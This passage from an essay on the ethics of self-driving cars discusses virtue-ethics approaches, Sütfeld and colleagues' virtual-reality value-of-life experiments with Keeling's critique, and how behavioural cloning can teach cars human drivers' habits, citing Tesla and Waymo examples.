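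To build such cars, Gibea and Uszkai borrow the idea of digital duplicates from John Danaher and Sven Nyholm. These are "partial, at least semi-autonomous, digital recreations of real people". A chatbot that imitates a particular person is one example. Gibea and Uszkai propose that a self-driving car should be a digital duplicate of an idealised version of the median driver in the place where it operates. A car in Cairo would duplicate an idealised Cairo driver, and would need different training for New York.

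Some developers already train cars to copy recorded human driving, a method called behavioural cloning. Gibea and Uszkai object that this method has no ethical framework for deciding which driving to copy. In their scheme, most of the work would fall to data curators, who would pick out and label examples of wise driving for developers to train the car on. Gibea and Uszkai have not yet built or tested such a system, so the case for it rests on argument and on two examples from Bucharest.

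### A Bucharest lane change, step by step

In the first example, a road widens from three lanes to four. Lane 1 mostly carries traffic going straight ahead to an overpass. Lanes 3 and 4 are for turning right, but lane 4 begins only where the road widens. At rush hour most drivers want to turn right, so a long queue forms in lane 3. Other drivers turning right wait in lane 2, which is meant for traffic going straight ahead, and move into lane 4 as soon as it opens. Some drivers in lane 3 also want to move into lane 4, and no traffic rule determines who goes first.

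Good drivers join the queue in lane 3, because using lane 2 would undercut the people already in the queue. They regard the drivers in lane 2 as free riders, and some good drivers block the way into lane 4 to stop them. Gibea and Uszkai agree that some of the drivers in lane 2 are free riding.

But the drivers in lane 2 may also be helping, because the queue would stretch much further back if everyone who wanted to turn right waited in lane 3. They delay drivers who want to go straight ahead in lane 2, but only slightly as long as lane 1 has space for those drivers. If traffic to the overpass grew, the same manoeuvre would hold up many more people. So whether using lane 2 is reasonable depends partly on how many cars are going straight ahead, which changes during the day.

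A wise driver recognises that neither group is simply in the wrong. Such a driver tolerates the people coming from lane 2, doesn't block them to make a point, and takes no needless risk to get ahead. After several years the authorities in effect made the informal practice official by putting up a barrier that keeps cars from lane 3 out of lane 4 and lets cars from lane 2 move into it freely.

Suppose a self-driving car had reached this junction before the barrier went up. If its developers had made the traffic rules a strict filter, it would always have queued in lane 3, even when lane 2 was the better choice. If they had trained it on selected examples of human driving, its behaviour would have depended on how those examples were labelled. One curator might have marked the drivers in lane 2 as free riders, while another might have accepted both lanes. Gibea and Uszkai suggest that the idea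 of driving phronesis would help curators to choose. They would at least have to ask who benefits from a manoeuvre and who is made worse off by it. But two thoughtful curators could still disagree, and the definition of phronesis would not settle the matter.

In the second example, drivers break a rule openly. At another Bucharest junction, cars going straight ahead regularly drive over a painted traffic island to reach their lane, which frees space for others and, according to Gibea and Uszkai, endangers nobody. A few metres on is another painted island that is dangerous to cross. Local drivers know which island they can safely cross, and a car trained to imitate them would have to learn this too. Its manufacturer would then be selling a product that deliberately breaks traffic law. A human driver who crosses the island risks a fine, but the company would be making lawbreaking a policy for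 its whole fleet. Germany's 2021 bill requires self-driving cars to obey traffic rules, so it would probably not allow this.

### Scoring character, act and outcome

Some philosophers and psychologists have tried to represent character in a form a computer can process. In 2014, Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine proposed the agent–deed–consequence model of how people make moral judgements. In this model, people combine their evaluations of the agent's character and intentions, the deed itself, and its consequences into an overall judgement. The three parts correspond roughly to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism.

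In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) illustrate the model with three drivers. A conscientious ambulance driver who drives carefully and gets a burned patient to hospital in time scores well on every part. A terrorist who kills pedestrians with a car scores badly on every part. The hard case is a drug dealer who drives a bleeding child carefully to hospital, where the child dies.

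For self-driving cars, Pflanzer and colleagues suggest giving each part a value between 0 and 1, along with a weight. The simplest way to combine them would be a weighted sum:

M = w₁A + w₂D + w₃C

Here A, D and C are the scores for agent, deed and consequence, and M is the moral acceptability of the manoeuvre. Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the manoeuvre is exceeding the speed limit on an empty road. Breaking the limit gives D a score of 0.2, and the probable safe arrival gives C a score of 0.8. If the passenger is badly injured, the purpose of the trip might give A a score of 0.9, for a total of 0.66. If the passenger is late for work, A might be 0.4 and the total 0.46. A developer could set a threshold between the two totals. The weights would then work like the penalties in a planner's cost function, and somebody would have to choose them.

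Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 457 professional ethicists for *Goodness behind a wheel*, the largest test of the model on traffic cases so far. Each ethicist rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was in two everyday stories, on a scale from 1 to 10. In one, a parent is driving a child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. The researchers varied whether the parent was caring or abusive, whether the parent stopped or sped up to beat the red light, and whether they arrived on time or had a minor crash. In the other, a man takes a cat to the vet. About half the ethicists read the stories, and the rest watched animated clips.

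The researchers also showed 146 students 15 clips each, based on five stories, in a room with a 360-degree screen. The table shows how many points a good character, obeying the rules or a good outcome added to the average rating. The students' figures are based on their ratings of what was acceptable to them personally.

| | Ethicists reading text | Ethicists watching clips | Students watching clips |
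|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.06 | +3.72 | +3.27 |
| Obeying traffic rules | −1.37 | +1.66 | +0.88 |
| Good outcome | +1.97 | +0.13 | +0.73 |

Character was the only part with a clear positive effect in all three groups. This fits the virtue ethicists' complaint that the trolley debate focuses on rules and consequences and leaves out character, which people also care about. Ethicists who favoured different moral theories weighed the three parts similarly, so perhaps people who disagree about theory could still agree on how a car should behave in ordinary traffic.

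The other results are less stable. Ethicists who read the stories rated drivers who broke the rules higher than drivers who obeyed them, and Cecchini and colleagues have no compelling explanation for this. In the 2025 survey by Pflanzer and colleagues, 274 philosophers read nearly identical stories, and obeying the rules raised their ratings by 2.73 points, more than either of the other parts. Developers would therefore build very different cars depending on which survey they took the weights from.

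Adding up the three parts also seems to be the wrong formula, because a good outcome would then raise the ratings of good and bad drivers by the same amount. In the 2025 survey, a good outcome raised the average rating of a bad driver from 3.40 to 4.16, but that of a good driver from 5.09 to 7.17.

The result for character is also the hardest to apply to self-driving cars. The drivers in the stories were human, and the researchers showed their characters through acts such as child abuse and cruelty to a stray dog. A self-driving car only drives, so it cannot show character in these ways. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that its driving style could take the place of character, since people may see hard acceleration as aggressive and letting others go first as kind. But driving style is what the car does on the road, which the model already counts as the deed. The surveys do not show how much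 weight people would give to a car's "character" once they had judged its driving.

### Does virtue ethics help in a crash?

The legal scholar Jeffrey Gurney examined what several moral theories imply for cars in unavoidable crashes, and found it difficult to derive an answer from virtue ethics. Nyholm agrees that virtue ethics offers few ideas about how a car should crash. An engineer who has to program a response to the child and the adult will learn little from the advice to do what a wise person would do.

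Wapniarski (2025), in *Aristotelian Virtue Ethics as an Impasse-Resolver for the Discussion Surrounding Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that neither consequentialist nor deontological reasoning has produced a satisfactory answer to crash dilemmas, and that appealing to the law only raises the question of what the law should be. On his view, virtue ethics shifts attention from abstract dilemmas to how well the system performs. The most ethical policy is then to keep improving the system so that it has fewer accidents, and the "moral dilemma" does not arise. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, manufacturers would similarly say that they are programming cars to be safe, not really programming trolley problems.

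Steady improvement would save lives, and a utilitarian or a member of the German commission would want it too. But it would only make dilemmas rarer, and a car that faces one still has to do something. Nyholm warns that it would be "deeply irresponsible" to plan only for accidents where the best response is obvious and hope that others will be rare.

A better reply is that the other theories also have difficulty here. The German commission had twenty rules and still could not settle the case of the child and the adult. Utilitarians and deontologists disagree about it among themselves. If no theory can supply a convincing formula, it is unfair to fault virtue ethicists for lacking one.

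However, Aristotle's account suggests why virtue should be especially unhelpful in dilemmas. People acquire phronesis through experience, and even a driver with forty years on the road, who has merged thousands of times and learned from the results, has probably never had to choose between two pedestrians. Developers could train cars on simulated dilemmas, but somebody would first have to decide which responses were right, and no group of experienced drivers could tell them. It is therefore reasonable for Gibea and Uszkai to limit their proposal to everyday coordination, where there are wise drivers for a car to learn from.

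### Can a car act for the right reasons?

Constantinescu and Crisp argue that AI systems can behave virtuously but cannot be virtuous. In the Aristotelian tradition, a virtuous agent performs the right actions, with the right feelings, in the right way. Present machines have no feelings, but Constantinescu and Crisp set that requirement aside because supporters of moral machines would call it unfair. They divide "in the right way" into two conditions, right reasons and right circumstances, and test AI against these and the requirement of right actions.

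Constantinescu and Crisp illustrate the condition about actions with a child in the path of a vehicle. A person or a robot might push the child to safety, or a stone rolling down a hillside might happen to do the same. They accept that a sophisticated robot is more like the person than the stone, and even allow that AI might soon act with knowledge and choose actions for their own sake. But the robot still would not act from the kind of firm character a person builds over a lifetime.

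A virtuous person has made the reasons for acting well part of how they live, so they act well without an inner struggle. An AI system calculates its decisions mathematically from its training data, and Constantinescu and Crisp deny that this is moral deliberation. The condition about circumstances requires phronesis, which they think depends on a personal history and an idea of a good life. Training could make a machine appear to have phronesis, but at most this would be competence without comprehension. They also point out that there is no agreed set of moral truths to train it on.

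Gibea and Uszkai accept nearly all of this, which is why they call their version functional. It makes no difference to a cyclist whether a car leaves a wide gap out of concern or because of a calculation. In AI4Europe's *Ethics for Machines?* (2021), the philosopher Vincent Müller points out that Aristotle also used the word "virtue" for whatever makes a thing good at its purpose, so sharpness is a virtue in a knife. In this sense, a car can have virtues without having reasons or obligations. Müller says the obligations belong to its makers, who are responsible if it doesn't contribute to the overall good. *Clockwork Courage* (Okamoto, 2023), a defence of virtuous robots, starts from the practical point that robots whose work affects people's well-being need something inside them that regulates their behaviour.

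The reply works as long as the car keeps behaving well, but understanding also affects how people behave when conditions change. Drivers in Bucharest know why they use lane 2. If the overpass became busy, a thoughtful driver would see that the practice now held everyone up and would stop using the lane that way. A car that had learned the practice as a pattern might continue until its developers noticed and retrained it. Better training may reduce this problem, and developers can test for it by changing the conditions that justify a practice and checking whether the car's behaviour changes too. Constantinescu and Crisp's argument is therefore a good reason to test functional phronesis in unfamiliar conditions, though only a weak reason to reject it.

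### Local habit and virtue

A car that learns from local drivers may learn their faults. If most drivers in a city fail to stop for people waiting at crossings, a car that copies the median driver will not stop either. Gibea and Uszkai recognise the danger of treating a habit as a virtue, and building it into cars, simply because it is common. Facts about what people do cannot by themselves establish what they ought to do, a principle known as the is–ought gap.

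They reply that the cars would copy only virtuous driving, so what the cars learn is already an "ought", even though observers can describe it as a fact about certain drivers. They also want developers to take account of feedback from everyone who uses the roads, including pedestrians and cyclists. The proposal covers only some traffic problems, within existing institutions, so a car could copy how people merge in Bucharest without copying how fast they drive past schools.

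The first answer needs a way to tell virtuous driving from merely common driving, and the idea of an "idealised median driver" doesn't provide one. The median driver is defined statistically, but idealising that driver means removing faults, which requires already knowing which habits are faults. People who drive everywhere and people who walk everywhere are likely to list different ones.

Consulting pedestrians and cyclists is the more promising answer, because they suffer from driving habits that drivers may no longer notice. It also changes the proposal, because if pedestrians can overrule drivers about what counts as good driving, the standard comes partly from consultation. Someone must then decide whom to consult and what to do when they disagree. Gibea and Uszkai mention regulators and the companies that prepare the data, but do not say which should make the final decision.

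Engineers have a less ambitious idea of good driving that avoids part of this problem. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) describes "roadmanship", which emphasises driving predictably and anticipating what others will do, much as a competent and careful human driver does. British law uses a similar driver as its safety standard. Predictability is easier to measure than virtue, but it doesn't settle how to treat people fairly, since a car that never stops at crossings is also predictable.

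### What a good driver does about the child

Virtue ethics has the most to offer before a child appears from between parked cars. A good driver would already have slowed down beside the cars and would be watching for feet beneath them.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a child steps out 12 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to begin braking, then slows by 8 metres per second every second. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 7 metres before the brakes act and hits the child at about 38 kilometres per hour. At 30 kilometres per hour, it stops after about 8.5 metres, more than 3 metres short of the child, so the driver who slowed down doesn't face the dilemma.

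Slowing down has drawbacks, and virtue ethicists have no exact speed to recommend. The car would be safer still at walking pace, but other drivers might then overtake it dangerously. Phronesis is supposed to help a driver judge the reasonable speed for that street at that hour, and experienced drivers do have relevant knowledge. They know that the end of the school day calls for more caution than midnight.

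If the car cannot stop and the pavement is empty, a wise driver would swerve onto it, knowing that the rule against driving on pavements exists to protect people.

With an adult on the pavement, the virtues conflict. Care for a vulnerable child may be a reason to swerve, while justice towards the adult is a reason to stay in lane. Aristotle did not rank these virtues for such a case, and two people of excellent character could choose differently. Virtue ethicists can still rule out acting from some motives, such as hitting the adult to avoid damaging the car. But the idea of a good driver does not give the planner the definite response it needs.

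The engineers who have to choose that response also need virtues. Honest engineers would tell regulators and the public which way their cars will turn and why, and would not leave the choice to a kerb penalty set for ordinary traffic. Pedestrians would then at least know about the choice and could object to it before anyone was hurt.

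## Cars that imitate human moral behaviour

The simplest form of the imitation position is that cars should make the same moral decisions as people in the same circumstances. Researchers can discover those decisions by experiment, before anyone agrees on a moral theory or a model of the good driver. Gibea and Uszkai, by contrast, want cars to copy wise drivers, which requires somebody to decide first which drivers are wise.

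### The argument from context

Four researchers at Osnabrück University's Institute of Cognitive Science made the case for imitation in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017). They start from the finding that people's moral decisions depend heavily on context. People respond differently to the lever and the footbridge, for example, and the way they encounter a dilemma can also matter. In one experiment the paper cites, about 10 per cent of people who read the footbridge story chose to push the man, compared with up to 70 per cent in virtual reality. Such results suggest a difference between moral judgement, what people say is right in a dilemma, and moral action, what they do when placed in it.

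Sütfeld and colleagues' next premise is that nobody has a complete model of how people make these moral decisions. Some psychologists describe a contest between emotion and reasoning, others one between habits attached to actions and predictions about outcomes. Without a complete model, researchers can't work out what people would do on a suburban road from their answers to trolley problems. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that an ethical system for cars should be based on decisions people made in the same context. The system need not reproduce the thinking behind those decisions, and for a narrow range of situations, a simple formula that predicts them may be enough.

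The argument also needs the premise that a car's decisions ought to agree with people's. Sütfeld and colleagues call such agreement "an important criterion" but say little in its defence. In public, one of them treated it as an open question. Peter König said that society still had to decide whether machines should act just like humans, according to Design Engineering's *Can autonomous vehicles make moral and ethical decisions?*

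Noah Goodall, the transport researcher who gave the example of the motorcyclist's helmet, had already proposed another way for cars to learn from people. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) compares ethics to translation, where software that learned from examples did much better than software that followed experts' rules. Under his plan, developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists would first agree on rules, such as that an injury is better than a death. People would then score possible responses to simulated and recorded crashes as more or less ethical. A neural network would learn from these scores, but the original rules would still limit what it could do. Later, the software would also explain its decisions in ordinary language.

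Goodall would give raters no time limit, because he wants the car to learn what people believe is right. He warns that a car that learned from drivers' behaviour might push another vehicle into oncoming traffic to avoid a collision, as a frightened driver might.

### Choosing whom to hit

Sütfeld and colleagues tested their approach on 105 people, mostly university students and visitors to a philosophy conference. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and sat at the wheel of a simulated car on a suburban road. Two obstacles appeared out of the fog, one in each lane. The participant could switch lanes with the arrow keys until the car was about 15 metres away, but could not brake. Just before impact, the scene froze and faded to black.

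The researchers used 17 obstacles, which included objects, animals, single people and groups, and sometimes left one lane empty. Participants had four seconds to choose in the slow condition and one second in the fast condition. Each participant made nine choices in each condition. After excluding four participants, the researchers analysed 909 choices per condition.

They then fitted a value-of-life model, a statistical model that gives each kind of potential victim one number and predicts choices from the differences. Leaving aside two small adjustments for the lanes, the chance that a driver spares A and hits B is:

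P(spare A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v(A) − v(B)))

Here v(A) and v(B) are the two values. If they are equal, the chance of sparing A is 50 per cent. If A's value is 3 higher, the chance is about 95 per cent. The chance depends only on the difference between the values, so adding ten to every value would not change it.

In the slow condition the boy's value was 2.76 and the man's was 2.12, a difference of 0.64. The model therefore predicts that a driver who must hit one of them will spare the boy with a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.64), or about 65.5 per cent.

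A car could imitate this figure in two ways, and fitting the model does not determine which one counts as imitation. It could choose at random with the same odds, so that the boy would survive about 655 of 1,000 such crashes. Or it could always do what most people would do, so that the boy would always survive and the man would always die. Choosing at random matches the participants more closely, but few people would want a car to decide by chance who dies. Always following the majority turns a modest preference into a fixed rule for a whole fleet.

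### How well the numbers predict

Sütfeld and colleagues compared three models, testing each on choices they had held back while fitting it.

| Model | What receives its own number | Parameters | Correct with four seconds | Correct with one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Each possible pair of obstacles | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Obstacle | Each obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Cluster | Each of five categories | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

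The pairing model allows circular preferences. In the slow condition, it ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer, and the deer above the goat. The obstacle model, which is the value-of-life model described above, rules this out by placing every obstacle on a single scale. It still predicted choices slightly better, because the pairing model had so many parameters that it fitted chance patterns in the data. Sütfeld and colleagues concluded that a single scale can describe people's choices in this kind of dilemma.

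The 91.6 per cent figure is weaker evidence that the model can predict choices between two people. Many of the pairs were easy, such as a person and an animal, and a model can get these right if it has learned only to put people first. With 153 possible pairs, each came up about six times per condition. The man and the woman were paired five times in the slow condition. The model gave the man a 41.8 per cent chance of being hit, but participants hit him four times out of five. Sütfeld and colleagues had also excluded three participants whose choices went against the model more than half the time. That may be reasonable if they had misunderstood the task, but it also removes anyone who understood it and disagreed with the majority.

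Participants made many more mistakes when they had only a second. When one lane was empty and the other held an obstacle, they hit the obstacle in 2.8 per cent of slow trials and 12.0 per cent of fast ones. Since hardly anyone would do this on purpose, Sütfeld and colleagues used these collisions to estimate how often people pressed the wrong key. The range of fitted values was also half as wide in the fast condition as in the slow one.

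Sütfeld and colleagues take the mistakes as a reason to let software decide, since drivers in real emergencies usually have less than a second. This is sensible, but it creates a problem for their argument that a car should match human decisions made in the same context. That context includes the panic, so a faithful copy would sometimes hit an obstacle beside an empty lane. An engineer who uses the four-second data has already decided that some human choices deserve copying more than others, and needs a reason for this that does not come from the data.

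### Age and sex

The cluster model gave each human the same value, whether man, woman or child. It predicted choices almost exactly as well as the obstacle model and did better on a statistical measure that penalises unnecessary parameters. An engineer who wanted to imitate these participants could therefore ignore age and sex and lose almost no accuracy. The car would also comply with the German ban on distinguishing between potential victims by personal characteristics.

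With the child in the road and the adult on the pavement, the cluster model's values cancel out, leaving only a mild reluctance to change lanes, which Sütfeld and colleagues estimated at 0.47 on the same scale. The formula then gives about a 62 per cent chance that the driver stays in lane and hits the child. But the experiment had two ordinary traffic lanes and no pavement, and the participants treated both lanes as equally acceptable places to drive. Sütfeld and colleagues leave the case of one person on a pavement and another who has carelessly stepped into the street for later research.

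The finding about age did not hold up in later studies. Sütfeld and colleagues had suspected that the first experiment contained too few choices between people. *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) reports two further studies with 85 and 93 participants, mostly students. In the second study, every obstacle was a person. Across both studies, participants spared children about 90 per cent of the time, women about 60 per cent and elderly people about 10 per cent.

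An engineer could no longer treat equal values as an accurate summary of how people behave. To imitate these students, a car would have to estimate pedestrians' ages and steer towards the oldest. German law forbids this, and the 2019 paper acknowledges the conflict with the German commission's rules. If equal treatment is right, the reason cannot depend on how many trials an experiment included.

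### Is virtual reality necessary?

The 2019 studies mainly tested whether the method of asking changes the answers. In the first study, some participants wore headsets and had about four seconds to decide, while others used an ordinary screen with no time limit. Everybody saw some dilemmas as realistic street scenes and others as text with simple markers. In the second study, everyone wore a headset, and the researchers varied the time limit.

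Sütfeld and colleagues found that text and virtual reality seem to measure much the same thing, apart from some differences in preferences about age. Elderly people fared somewhat better in the realistic scenes of the second study, perhaps because their age was harder to recognise. Cutting decision time to 1.2 or 1.6 seconds weakened the preferences about age, as one would expect if people made more mistakes.

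This weakens the original argument for imitation. In 2017 Sütfeld and colleagues used virtual reality because people might act differently on a simulated road than they say they would in a questionnaire. If actions and answers agree for traffic dilemmas, a cheap survey of stated preferences could produce nearly the same numbers. The footbridge result may not carry over, because people facing that dilemma weigh the number of lives saved against a rule forbidding killing with one's own hands, while people in the traffic experiments mostly compare victims.

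However, behaviour in virtual reality also differs from real moral action. The participants knew that nobody would die, and they never had to risk their own lives to spare someone else. The 2019 studies show that the results of two kinds of experiment agree, but a frightened driver on a real street may still behave differently from the participants in both.

### Does context-dependence imply particularism?

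In a commentary with the same title as the 2017 study, the philosopher Geoff Keeling (2017) accepts that people's moral intuitions vary with context but objects to what Sütfeld and colleagues conclude from this. They wrote that there is "no ground truth in our ethical intuitions that holds irrespective of context", which Keeling takes to mean particularism, the view that no set of principles determines the right act in every situation, so people must judge case by case. The opposite view is generalism.

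Evidence about people's intuitions cannot easily settle the dispute over particularism. People might respond differently to two dilemmas because no principle covers both, or because they apply a sound principle badly in one of them. Keeling argues that if the case for imitation depends on particularism, its supporters must explain how psychological data could establish particularism.

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) answer in *Response* that they were describing behaviour and took no side. They argue that anyone who wants to know how people decide in traffic should study them in traffic. A utilitarian who believes that one principle covers every case could agree with this.

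The reply defends the experiment successfully by giving a good reason to measure people's choices in realistic conditions, but this isn't a reason for cars to make the same choices. The 2017 paper went beyond measurement when it called value-of-life models "a viable solution for real world applications in self-driving cars". That recommendation doesn't depend on particularism, but it requires a reason to treat people's choices as a guide to what is right, which is the subject of Keeling's other objection.

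### From what drivers do to what cars should do

Keeling argues that Sütfeld and colleagues either infer how cars ought to behave directly from facts about how people behave, which runs into the is–ought gap, or hold, as a moral principle, that people's split-second choices determine the right thing to do in a crash. The second option is logically sound, but the principle needs a defence.

Keeling doubts that anyone can justify making cars imitate human moral behaviour. Designers can think carefully, unlike drivers in a crash, so he thinks people may reasonably expect better decisions from them. He would start with one of the best available moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism, even for a car that later improved by learning. He compares this to designing a car to weigh risks sensibly. An engineer would start with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational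 choice under uncertainty, which people have spent decades refining, rather than with what untrained people do.

Sütfeld and colleagues dispute that their participants' critical thinking had simply collapsed. Those with four seconds to choose were highly consistent, and choices under the shorter limit followed a similar pattern. They also point out that philosophers do not agree on which theory is best. Utilitarianism might require a car to hit a cyclist with a helmet rather than one without, and it has no agreed measure of harm.

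Their main answer is that they never meant to "unreflectively copy human behavior". Each number in the model is visible, so an engineer can change it or remove a factor to comply with the law or a moral theory. For example, setting the boy's 2.76 and the man's 2.12 to the same value gives them equal weight. They treat experimental results as starting values that higher rules can override. Experiments can also show where a moral theory conflicts with most people's intuitions or neglects something they care about, such as animals.

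The consistency of people's choices is a weak reply to Keeling. It shows that the choices were not arbitrary, but people can share a prejudice, and the treatment of elderly pedestrians in the 2019 studies may be an example. The disagreement among moral theories is a better reply, because it means that his alternative also requires someone to make a contested choice. However, this disagreement does not make a majority's behaviour right.

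Allowing rules to override any fitted value answers the objection that the method crudely copies people, but it gives the moral authority to whoever writes the rules. The experiment then only fills in what the rules leave open, which may be very little for choices between people. Under the German rules, an engineer would have to delete age and sex, which had the largest effects in 2019, and the choice between the child and the adult would again depend on the reluctance to change lanes.

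The case for imitating human behaviour is stronger where moral theories give no usable number. Sütfeld and colleagues ask what a car should do if it can either kill a dog almost certainly or take a 5 per cent risk of injuring a person. "People before animals" is a clear rule, but few people would kill a dog to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of bruising someone. There has to be a level of risk above which the rule applies, and observing what people do is a reasonable way to get a first estimate of it. A committee could then adopt or change that estimate for stated reasons, since the experiment would not prove it correct.

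### Learning from considered ratings

Keeling's objection about split-second choices does not apply to Goodall's proposal, because Goodall's raters have time to reflect. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried a small version of this proposal. They wrote 200 scenarios in which braking could not prevent a collision and the car had to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two people with no training in ethics picked the more ethical outcome from each pair they were shown. The researchers converted these preferences into a reward, using the same logistic formula as the value-of-life model, and trained software to maximise it.

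Mbrice and colleagues had hoped that the software would learn to minimise casualties, but it chose the action that would do so in only 42.5 per cent of test scenarios. In about half of the scenarios it favoured sacrificing itself, which the raters had tended to reward. It did much better when the researchers replaced the ratings with a reward they had designed.

Whether the software failed depends on what it was supposed to learn. It did badly by utilitarian standards, but it seems to have learned the raters' preferences quite well. Two raters are too few to show what people in general believe, but the result does show that reflection doesn't remove Keeling's problem. When the ratings and a moral theory disagree, the developer still has to decide whether the raters made a mistake or noticed something the theory leaves out.

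### Behavioural cloning

Developers already train cars to copy people, though usually for practical reasons. In behavioural cloning, a car records its sensor data and its human driver's actions. The software then learns to predict the driver's steering and speed, or the car's path, and is scored on how closely its predictions match the recording. Goodall mentions an early system at Carnegie Mellon University that learned to steer from two minutes of human driving.

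A well-known technical weakness of the method is that the software is trained only on situations its human teacher encountered. When it drives by itself, a small error may put the car in a position the teacher was never in, such as half a metre too close to the kerb, where the software is more likely to make another error. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), which uses a popular driving simulator, explains that accurate predictions on recordings are therefore not enough to show that a car can drive.

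Even so, developers of end-to-end systems have mostly relied on imitation, according to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (2026). Some use it deliberately to teach cars social behaviour. The review *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists behavioural cloning, a form of imitation, among the ways to reproduce how human drivers treat one another.

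Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president for AI, wrote after a conference talk that self-driving cars face "mini-trolley problems" all the time, such as whether to drive through a puddle or go round it by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he argued that robots trained on human data "learn values that are aligned with what humans value".

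Recordings of human driving contain values of a sort, and some are good. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), human drivers accept slightly more risk to themselves for the benefit of others, and a car that learned this would be better for other road users than one designed only to protect itself. But recordings show what drivers do, which may differ from what they value. Most people who speed past a school would not say that children's safety matters less than arriving a minute earlier. Recordings also come from people in cars, so pedestrians appear only as things that drivers reacted to.

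### Habits that cars can copy unnoticed

Behavioural cloning can hide bad habits because the training program treats the human driver's action as the correct answer. If drivers in the recordings usually do 44 kilometres per hour in a 30 zone, software that does the same gets an excellent score, higher than software that obeys the limit. The car can learn in the same way to pass cyclists too closely, roll through stop signs and fail to stop for people waiting at a crossing, all without an engineer approving these habits.

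The scoring also does not distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones. *DriveDPO* (2025) gives the example of a driver braking hard behind another vehicle. Under a standard imitation score, software that plans to stop two metres short of where the driver stopped gets the same penalty as software that plans to go two metres further, although only the second plan could cause a crash.

The choice of speed on the street with the parked cars is a moral matter. In the earlier example of a child who steps out 12 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour stops in time, while one travelling at 44 hits the child at about 27 kilometres per hour.

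It is hard to prove that a car on the road learned a particular habit from people. In July 2026 the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be drove about 400 kilometres with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system that still requires a driver to supervise it. The car broke the speed limit on most of the 30 km/h roads tested, averaging 44 km/h, and tried to overtake cyclists on streets where this is illegal, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). It was also courteous to pedestrians and cyclists, often letting them go first.

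The car may simply have been using the wrong speed limit, although it appears to have learned both the vices and the manners of human drivers. Tesla says that its cars match the speed of surrounding traffic, but *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the car displayed the wrong limit in 90 per cent of the 30 zones, often moments after correctly recognising the sign. American regulators are now examining whether Tesla's driverless taxis speed near schools, according to *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (Claims Journal, 2026).

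In other cases a company has chosen to make its cars drive more like people. In 2025 people noticed Waymo's cars making illegal U-turns and slowing at stop signs without fully stopping. Waymo confirmed that it had adjusted the programming to make its cars more confident and assertive, according to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025). One San Francisco pedestrian quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) preferred the cars when they followed traffic law strictly.

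Waymo's cars had already adapted to local drivers in one respect. When the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler stepped into a San Francisco crossing to test them, they often failed to stop. Waymo explained that a car might not stop if the cars beside it don't, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* This may be for safety, since a pedestrian who walks in front of a stopped car can be hit by one in the next lane. But it also means the cars give pedestrians less consideration wherever human drivers already give them little.

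### Choosing what to copy

One way developers can limit what a car picks up is to choose carefully which drivers it learns from. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) drew on recordings of busy streets but used only the path of the Waymo vehicle that made each recording, with an expert driver at the wheel. It left out the surrounding drivers because there was no guarantee that they drove well.

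A car can also imitate only part of human driving. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* describes a system that learns its path from people but chooses its speed by comparing several candidates against safety constraints. The designers separated the two to make training more reliable, because people drive the same path at many different speeds. The separation also keeps the system from learning to speed by copying human drivers.

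Developers can also train software without human examples by having it practise in simulation against copies of itself, a method known as self-play. This does not guarantee considerate driving either. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes software tested on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. It turned from the correct lane in all but one of 128 scenarios, but in one set of tests with a pedestrian on a crossing, it stopped to let the person cross only 39 per cent of the time. Human drivers show at least some consideration for pedestrians, and software that never learns from them may need a rule that requires it.

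All these developers are deciding which human behaviour a car should copy, much as Sütfeld and colleagues do when they let higher rules override their numbers. Outsiders can examine that decision more easily in a value-of-life model than in a cloned driving system. In a value-of-life model, a regulator can see that the boy has a higher number than the man and order the manufacturer to make them equal. A cloned system has no such number, so the regulator would have to test it in many simulated scenes or search the recordings for a pattern to find out whether it treats children and adults differently. In 2014, Goodall worried that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers inside a neural network, and that outsiders might discover it only after years of crashes.

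The two kinds of imitation also use data from different situations. Sütfeld and colleagues put people in dilemmas and recorded what they did. Behavioural cloning uses ordinary driving, in which hardly anyone has to choose between hitting a child in the road and an adult on the pavement. A car trained this way would respond to that choice by extending what it had learned from situations such as swerving round potholes and braking for dogs. It might stay in lane or mount the kerb, but it would not be copying a moral decision that a person had made.

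## Public votes and owners' settings

Researchers can ask people what they want self-driving cars to do, instead of watching what they do in a driving simulator. A government could then combine the answers into one rule for every car, or let each owner choose how their own car behaves.

### The case for asking the public

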